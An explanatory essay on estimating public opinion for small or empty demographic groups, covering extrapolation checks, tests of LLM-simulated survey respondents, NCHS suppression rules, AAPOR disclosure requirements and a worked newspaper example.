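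King and Zeng measure distance by dividing the difference on each trait by that trait's range and averaging the results. For example, the target might be Black Republicans over 65, with race and party coded as yes or no and age in four bands. A Black Republican aged 50 to 64 differs only in age, by one step out of a possible three, so the distance is 0.11. A White Republican over 65 is at 0.33, and a White Democrat under 30 is at 1. As a rule of thumb, they count the respondents who are closer to the target than two respondents typically are to each other. If there are hardly any, the estimate depends mainly on the model.

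They also check whether a prediction lies inside the *convex hull* of the data, the shape made by stretching a skin tightly around the data points. Predictions outside it require extrapolation. When they asked what would happen if the world's democracies became autocracies and vice versa, 71.6% of the cases fell outside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, because similar autocracies had existed, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was outside.

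For traits coded as yes or no, an empty cell always fails this check, because each combination is a corner of a cube and a corner never lies between other corners. An ordered trait such as age sometimes helps. Missing Black Republicans aged 50 to 64 still lie between those aged 30 to 49 and those over 65, but if the over-65s are missing, there is no older group on their other side.

Researchers need the distance checks only when they don't know the correct form of the model, which *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics, points out is usually the case. They can measure model dependence directly by fitting several reasonable models, discarding any that do clearly worse on nearby cells with respondents, and comparing the remaining predictions for the empty cell. The models should differ in ways that affect that prediction, such as the scale, the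 interactions and the treatment of age.

The resulting range is a minimum. King and Zeng warn that researchers tend to vary whatever is convenient, such as the list of control variables, and leave out models that might have changed the conclusion. For people with no address, all the models may also assume that having no address makes no difference to someone's opinion once age, income and party are known, and comparing the models can't test that assumption.

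### What an estimate means when nobody is in the group

Model dependence is a problem of accuracy, so it arises only if there is something to be accurate about. For a combination with no members, that depends on how one reads the number:

| Reading | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction about people who may come to exist | What over-65s who used social media as teenagers will think in 2055 | Wait and survey them |
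| A counterfactual about people who exist now | What today's 70-year-olds would think if they had used social media as teenagers | Sometimes an experiment, otherwise nothing |
| A description of the model | What a language model answers when given this persona | Run the same version again |

Some predictions about future groups can be checked fairly soon. For example, a country that plans to lower its voting age to 16 has no 16-year-old voters yet, but a researcher could store a dated estimate of their views on a policy and survey them after the first election. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts for existing populations in a similar way, using 250 poll questions asked after all sixteen of its language models had finished training. The models' estimates were as accurate on average as random samples of 7 to 49 people.

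An accurate estimate for one new group is weak evidence that a method works, because it could be right by luck. Recording forecasts for many groups that are about to form would be more informative. Each forecast also needs to state the conditions it assumes, since the future over-65s may have lived through a war or a depression that no model could have included.

The counterfactual is harder to check because nobody can observe the same person with and without a trait. Researchers can randomly give some people access to social media now and compare the two groups' average opinions, but they can't assign anyone a different adolescence or race. The question is also ambiguous. A person over 65 who used social media as a teenager could mean a 70-year-old who grew up in the 1970s but with social media, or a current 30-year-old aged by four decades.

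A persona prompt doesn't settle which change is meant. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) points out that altering one attribute in a prompt can also shift others that the prompt leaves unstated. For example, a model told about teenage social media use might also answer as someone better educated. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) recommends telling the model which attribute the researcher is varying and the distribution it comes from. This clarifies the question, but there are still no real respondents' answers to compare with the model's.

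There will never be anyone to survey in a structural zero, such as three-year-olds at secondary school, and it is hard to say what a world where such a group existed would involve. An estimate for the group can therefore be read only as a description of the model. That description is easy to verify and can be useful to someone studying the model's stereotypes, but it isn't evidence about people.

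### Whether to call the number opinion

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a post for his graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) distinguishes measurements from forecasts. A measurement has to correspond to something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast predicts an outcome that hasn't happened yet. A model can legitimately forecast an election from economic growth and the president's approval, without anyone interviewing voters, because the ballots will show whether it was right. On this view, an estimate for the future over-65s can be a forecast but not a measurement.

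One could reply that ordinary polls aren't pure measurements either. Recht notes that pollsters adjust their results with predictive models because they can't collect truly random samples, and he thinks there is still no satisfactory account of what it means to measure public opinion. Real people's answers are also unstable, and *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026) traces much of this instability to randomness in the respondents themselves. If polls don't measure fixed opinions, a simulated figure for an imaginary group might seem to differ from a poll result only in degree. Planners, such as those designing pensions, also need some idea of what people who don't exist yet will want.

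But unstable answers still come from someone, and asking the same people again shows how much their answers vary, whereas repeating a simulation of a nonexistent group shows only how much the model's output varies. Recht also doubts that a "person with demographics" is a sensible thing to study, since a list of traits doesn't determine what anyone thinks. The planners' argument justifies making forecasts, but not calling them opinion. "Estimated opinion" fairly describes a figure for people with no address, who do hold views. A figure for a combination of traits that no one has is either a forecast, with a date and conditions, or a model's output.

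### A good record on other groups

People who use simulations for unreachable groups often point to accurate results for groups that surveys can reach. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue that this "validate-then-simulate" reasoning, which some researchers have extended to small minorities and even to people in the past, can't rule out systematic bias. Simulated answers can safely replace real ones only if the test questions were not in the training data and the model's errors don't distort the quantity being estimated. Errors can distort it when they vary with people's traits, and a researcher who could be confident that this wasn't happening would hardly need the simulation.

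High accuracy doesn't establish that condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A method can also build an accurate record by staying close to the average. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), giving every cell the survey's overall average was at least as accurate as the language models in 157 of 164 comparisons.

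### Tests that need no respondents

Other tests use only the simulated answers, or the answers together with what experts expect. The earlier example of a model that follows a party stereotype helps show what these tests can detect. The model estimates that 25% of Republicans of every race support a policy, but the true figure for Black Republicans is 45%. If 25% is right for other Republicans and Black Republicans are 2.5% of the party, the true figure for all Republicans is 25.5%, so the model's estimate for the whole party is off by only half a percentage point.

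*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) tests models for *logical consistency*. Models rated how harmful various claims were on a six-point scale, as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If men's average rating for a claim is 2 and women's is 4, the overall average has to fall between them. A stricter test requires the same mix of men and women to explain the overall average on every claim. In this example, an overall average of 3 would imply that half the population are women. If men rated another claim 3, women rated it 5 and the overall average was 4.8, that would imply that 90% are women, so the two results could not come from the same population.

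The researchers ran 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. Only 12 put the average rating between the ratings for men and women on at least 80% of claims, the share the researchers set as acceptable, and only 19 passed the stricter test. Some failures may be noise, because when a model gives nearly the same rating for men and women, a small random error can push the average outside the gap.

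Consistency matters more for finely divided cells. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, asked GPT-4 and three Llama models about abortion, using personas with up to four traits, and combined the answers into estimates for the whole population. GPT-4's estimates for the same population contradicted each other. When the personas had no more than three traits (sex, race and education), its most common answer was that abortion should always be a woman's choice. When they also stated a religion, its most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only for rape, incest or danger to the woman's life.

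The models were more consistent about immigration, but Li and colleagues attribute this to the models giving nearly everyone the same answer. The party stereotype passes for a similar reason. If every Republican cell is at 25%, their average is also 25%, whatever the cells' sizes.

Neumann and colleagues also test whether simulated differences match *stakeholders' expectations*. Men and women were expected to agree on how harmful it is to claim that a circle is round, and to disagree about claims on abortion. None of nine models met both expectations. The abortion test required only a statistically significant gap, so a model could pass it while exaggerating the difference. An early version of GPT-3.5 passed that test with women's ratings 3.42 points above men's, nearly twice the gap of about 1.8 points in a small human survey. Only comparing it with the human survey showed how exaggerated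 the simulated gap was.

After fine-tuning on human ratings of 40 claims, GPT-3.5 passed every test of expectations but only 19% of the basic consistency tests and one of the four strict ones. Passing one kind of test therefore doesn't reliably predict passing the other.

Experts' expectations are least reliable for groups that nobody has interviewed, since the experts may hold the same stereotype as the model. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which models answering as members of a demographic group often gave answers closer to what outsiders expected of the group than to what its members said. Outsiders would probably find such answers convincing. In the example, an expert who knows that most Republicans oppose the policy would see nothing wrong with 25%.

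*Agreement among models* is weak evidence because models tend to make the same mistakes. The two strongest models that Bang and colleagues tested gave estimates much closer to each other than to the real answers. When the best model was off by more than 5 points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. A second model that learned the same party stereotype might put Black Republicans at 26%, which would appear to confirm the first model's estimate.

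Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement because it shows, even without survey responses, that at least one model is wrong. On a question about vaccine safety, for example, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini predicted universal agreement that vaccines are safe, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted far more scepticism than people expressed.

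*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how well disagreement among models warns of invalid estimates, using six models' answers to 60 questions in 12 countries. An estimate counted as invalid if it was off by more than 10 points. Given one invalid and one valid estimate of a country's opinion, the models disagreed more about the invalid one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For estimates of the difference between two countries, the figure was 87%. All six models shared 58% of the variance in errors, and their disagreement can't reveal this shared part. However, about two thirds of it was the same in every country, so it cancelled out of comparisons between countries.

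Even when models agree, they can be wrong more than half the time. Asking human respondents about the fifth of comparisons on which models disagreed most would have reduced the invalid share of the rest only from 64% to 55%. These figures exclude cases too uncertain to judge.

*Stability across prompts* is the easiest test to pass for the wrong reason. A model can ignore the persona and give the same answer however the researcher describes it. Robbani found, for example, that replacing the whole identity barely changed Mistral-7B's answers. Answers based on the party stereotype are also stable, because the persona is still a Republican when the researcher rewords the prompt.

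*Compared to What?* (2026) suggests a more demanding version, which compares the effect of changing a trait with the effect of a harmless paraphrase. If changing "Black" to "White" moves the answer by 2 points and rewording a sentence also moves it by 2 points, there is no sign that the model is using race. The model that answers 25% for every Republican would fail this test. But a model that treated Black Republicans as especially loyal to the party, and put their support at 10%, would pass despite being 35 points too low, because its answer would change with race and stay stable under paraphrase.

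## Deciding whether to publish an estimate

After every available test, someone still has to decide whether an estimate is good enough to publish. Official statisticians make this decision for every small group in every table, so they rely on fixed rules.

### When official statisticians leave a number out

The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which publishes US government health figures, follows the rules for percentages in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017). A percentage needs at least 30 respondents and an *effective sample size* of at least 30. The effective sample size is the number of respondents divided by the design effect, which measures how much weighting and clustering increase the variance. Forty respondents with a design effect of 1.5 give an effective sample size of about 27, so NCHS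 would not publish the percentage.

A figure that passes this test also needs a reasonably narrow 95% interval:

| Width of the interval | Decision |
|---|---|
| 5 points or less | Publish |
| Between 5 and 30 points | Publish if the width is at most 130% of the percentage itself |
| 30 points or more | Suppress |

The 130% limit matters for uncommon answers. If 10 of 100 people say yes, the interval runs from about 5% to 18%. Its width is 127% of the estimate, so it just passes. If 6 of 60 say yes, the estimate is still 10%, but the interval is about 17 points wide and fails. NCHS could still publish the 90% who said no, with a footnote warning that the 10% figure may be unreliable.

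Thirty Black Republicans who split evenly on a policy would meet the minimum sample size, but their confidence interval would be about 37 points wide. An evenly split group needs nearly 50 respondents to meet the width limit. The cutoffs are conventions, since an interval 29 points wide is hardly more useful than one 31 points wide. NCHS lets analysts who evaluate each figure individually argue for an exception, but the report must include a note about it.

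### Applying the rules to a model

These rules assume that a narrow interval comes from having enough respondents, but with partial pooling it need not. In the earlier example, 30 respondents and a regression gave an estimate of 51% with an interval about 17 points wide, which passes easily. But the regression alone, with no respondents from the cell, had an interval about 20 points wide and would pass too. A limit on width therefore doesn't prevent someone from publishing an estimate for a group with no respondents.

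The rules don't work at all for simulated respondents, because 10,000 of them would give an interval about 2 points wide however wrong the model was. In Verasight's test, Morris and colleagues found that increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

The best substitute for sample size is the method's error on comparable groups hidden from it, after subtracting the noise floor. For a 95% interval to be less than 30 points wide, the root mean squared error must be below 15/1.96, or about 7.7 points. This threshold is adapted from the NCHS limit and is not an official rule. In the Korean comparison, MRP would meet the threshold on hidden cells with 800 respondents but not with 50. The bias-corrected simulations would not meet it at either size.

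The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR)'s *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) has a comparable rule for surveys that don't use random sampling, where any margin of error also depends on a model. Researchers may report a measure of precision for these surveys only if they describe the model in detail and explain how they validated its assumptions.

### What the estimate is for

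How much error is acceptable depends on what would happen if the estimate were wrong. Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), and his team wrote guidelines for political parties on simulated focus groups. The factors in the guidelines are the purpose of the exercise, how risky the decision is, whether the party can reverse it, and how closely the simulation resembles real voters. Novelli sees little risk in using simulations for internal brainstorming, but he would not let a party use one to decide whether to join an alliance.

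For a small group, the safest use of simulation is drafting questions, because a person can check each question before any respondent sees it. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report that AAPOR commissioned, describes having a language model complete a questionnaire repeatedly to find confusing wording and faulty skip patterns. A run that exposes a confusing question is useful even if the simulated opinions are wrong.

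Rothschild and colleagues also suggest that simulation may help researchers decide which groups to sample more heavily. Errors in a simulation used this way can waste money or reduce precision, but usually not by much. Suppose a simulation puts a group's support for a policy at 80%. A planner who wants a 5-point margin of error would calculate that 246 interviews are enough. If the group is actually split evenly, the margin will be 6.2 points instead of 5, and the planner will see the mistake in the interview results.

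When an estimate is used to set policy, there may be no later interviews to reveal an error. If a health department closes a telephone service because a simulation put a group's support for it at 20%, when the real figure is 60%, the group loses a service that most of its members wanted. An estimate based on no real respondents is not good enough for a decision like this, even if the method has been accurate on average.

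### One request, from question to decision

Suppose a newspaper wants to report that most Black Republicans over 65 favour a policy. It has a survey of 20,000 adults, including 30 members of the group. As in the earlier example, 62% of the 30 are in favour after weighting, while a regression predicts 48%. Before calculating anything else, the newspaper's researcher writes down what each result will lead to:

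| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the group have any members? | Continue | Refuse |
| Does the direct estimate meet the NCHS limits? | Publish it | Try partial pooling |
| Is partial pooling's error on hidden groups below 7.7 points? | Publish the estimate, labelled as a model's | Collect more data, or refuse if that is impossible |
| Does adding simulated answers reduce that error by at least 1 point? | Add them and say so in the label | Leave them out |
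| Does the interval support the newspaper's claim? | Print the claim | Print only the estimate, or collect more data |

The group exists, so the researcher moves on to the direct estimate. Thirty respondents with equal weights would just meet the minimum effective sample size of 30, and any unequal weighting would put it below that. Even with equal weights, the interval runs from about 43% to 79%, which is too wide to publish. With 60 respondents and the same result, the interval would be about 26 points wide, and the newspaper could publish the direct estimate.

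Partial pooling gives 51%, with a standard error of 4.4 points if the model is right. The researcher checks the model on similar groups that have more respondents, such as younger Black Republicans and older Hispanic Republicans, but gives it only 30 people from each. Most test groups should belong to a party that is unusual for their race, because a model that works for older White Republicans could still fail for the target group. The researcher also needs to test the model on many questions, because the benchmarks are small.

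Suppose the error on these groups is 5.5 points, a quarter larger than the model's own figure. The researcher widens the interval to match, so that it runs from 41% to 62%. The newspaper can publish this as a model estimate. If the error had been 9 points, the interval would have been 35 points wide, and the newspaper would have needed more interviews.

Next, the researcher uses a language model to simulate the group. Simulated support is 27%, compared with 26% for Republicans in general, so the model is probably not using race or age. Adding the simulated answers to the regression reduces the error on hidden groups by only 0.2 points, so the researcher leaves them out. Including them would have made sense if the error had fallen from 5.5 points to 4.

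If the survey had included no members of the group, a simulation would have to meet the same 7.7-point limit on hidden groups and also beat the additive prediction. The newspaper could then publish the result as a model prediction; otherwise, it should not publish an estimate.

Finally, the researcher should check whether the estimate supports the story. The interval includes 50%, so the newspaper can report that about half the group favours the policy, but not that most do. It could pay for more interviews instead. If 62% of 300 respondents were in favour, partial pooling would give 59%. The interval, again widened by a quarter, would run from 53% to 65%, and the newspaper could report that most of the group favours the policy. If the editor won't pay for the interviews but still wants to print "most", the researcher should refuse.

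### What professional bodies require

AAPOR's code does not forbid simulated responses, but it requires researchers to identify them as AI-generated, explain how they produced them and report the number of human responses. Researchers must also state what the AI did and whether anyone checked its output, and acknowledge the AI tools' limitations. If someone asks how many people a subgroup figure is based on, researchers have 30 days to answer.

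Rothschild and colleagues are more cautious about small groups, warning that the risk increases when researchers use simulated responses to fill in demographic groups that are sparse or absent in the human data. They also think simulations are probably least accurate for the groups that cost most to reach, which are the ones people most want to simulate.

Market researchers have similar rules. The international code from ICC/Esomar (2025) requires them to tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas and how much human oversight there was, and to be open about gaps in how well their data represent the target group. When they publish findings, they and their clients must disclose any significant role that synthetic data played. In *Code in Action*, Courtright advises members of the Insights Association, an American trade body, not to present synthetic data as equivalent to real answers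 without validation. She also raises the question of consent, because people who answered one survey may not expect a company to use their answers to build simulations.

Some pollsters don't publish simulated opinion at all. Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that the centre does not use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion, although its researchers may use AI to write code or categorise open-ended answers. Pew has simulated respondents only as an experiment. The poll aggregator 50+1 excludes both simulated respondents and predictions from purely statistical models.

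### What to disclose

A reader needs enough information to judge the estimate and, ideally, to repeat it:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of real respondents, in total and in the group | Simulated respondents don't count toward the sample size |
| Language model, exact version and dates of use | A provider can change a model without changing its name |
| Full prompts, settings and number of runs | Small changes can alter the estimate |
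| Source of the personas and anyone it leaves out | The source may not cover the whole group |
| Error and coverage on comparable hidden groups | This is the best evidence of accuracy |
| The estimate without simulated answers | Readers can see how much the simulation changed it |

AAPOR's code requires researchers to disclose the total number of human responses and the dates of data collection. Rothschild and colleagues recommend also disclosing the model version, prompts and settings when a study needs to be reproducible, and they urge journals to require this. The code requires researchers to say how they validated the AI's output, but not what error they found. A publisher could therefore comply by stating that staff had reviewed the results, even if nobody had tested the method on any small group.

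Rothschild and colleagues' sample wording for a fully simulated study includes the sentence "A margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses." This is right about sampling error, but a publisher should still give some measure of accuracy, which can be based on errors on hidden groups. The sample wording also begins by saying that the results come from 500 synthetic responses, although the same report advises against giving such counts because they reveal little about quality.

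For the newspaper's estimate, a suitable note might be:

> This is a model estimate. It combines the answers of 30 Black Republicans over 65 with a regression fitted to the other 19,970 people in our survey. We estimate that 51% of the group favour the policy, with a 95% interval from 41% to 62%. In tests on similar groups, the typical error was 5.5 points. We tested AI-generated answers but did not use them.

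A note that an estimate is simulated should appear next to the figure. 50+1 describes an Axios article reporting that 88% of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem. The article looked like any other poll report, but the respondents were AI agents from a company called Aaru. The survey release explained this only at the bottom, so anyone who repeated the 88% could easily have missed it.

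### Speaking for a group

Disclosure doesn't answer the objection that simulating a marginalised group's opinions replaces hearing from its members. In Pew Research Center's interview, Courtney Kennedy argues that leaders learn from polls what hardships people face and what they want the government to do. Real respondents can also refuse to answer, or explain that the question misses the point. Simulation removes both options and may understate disagreement within the group. If members of a group have declined to take part in surveys, simulating their answers also overrides that choice.

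Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a Syracuse University professor whom Karpas also interviewed, worries about politicians learning what the public thinks from AI and then repeating it to the public. The risk is especially high for a small group, because few people know enough of its members to notice if the AI's description is wrong.

Supporters of publishing reply that leaving a group out of the data also silences it. If a survey of 1,000 people reports results only for groups with at least 30 respondents, it will usually leave out any group that makes up less than 3% of the population. The same groups will be missing each time, and officials may assume that they think like everyone else. For these groups, an uncertain estimate could be better than none.

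I think this reply justifies publishing estimates for small groups, but it gives little support to simulation in particular. Partial pooling also produces an estimate, and it uses the answers of the members who took part. In the newspaper's case, the answers of those 30 people moved the estimate from 48% to 51%, while a simulation based only on a description of the group would not have used them. The reply is stronger when there are no respondents and no prospect of finding any, but that is also when errors are hardest to detect.

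A funder could be persuaded to pay for interviews by a simulation that suggests a group has unusual needs, but could also decide interviews are unnecessary if the simulation seems to answer the question. A publisher can reduce the risk of discouraging interviews by stating beside the estimate how many members were interviewed and how many more interviews a direct estimate would need.

A publisher that decides not to print an estimate can still list the group. NCHS adds a footnote explaining why it has suppressed a figure, and the newspaper could likewise note that only 30 members of the group answered. Readers would then know that the group exists and that too few of its members have been asked.
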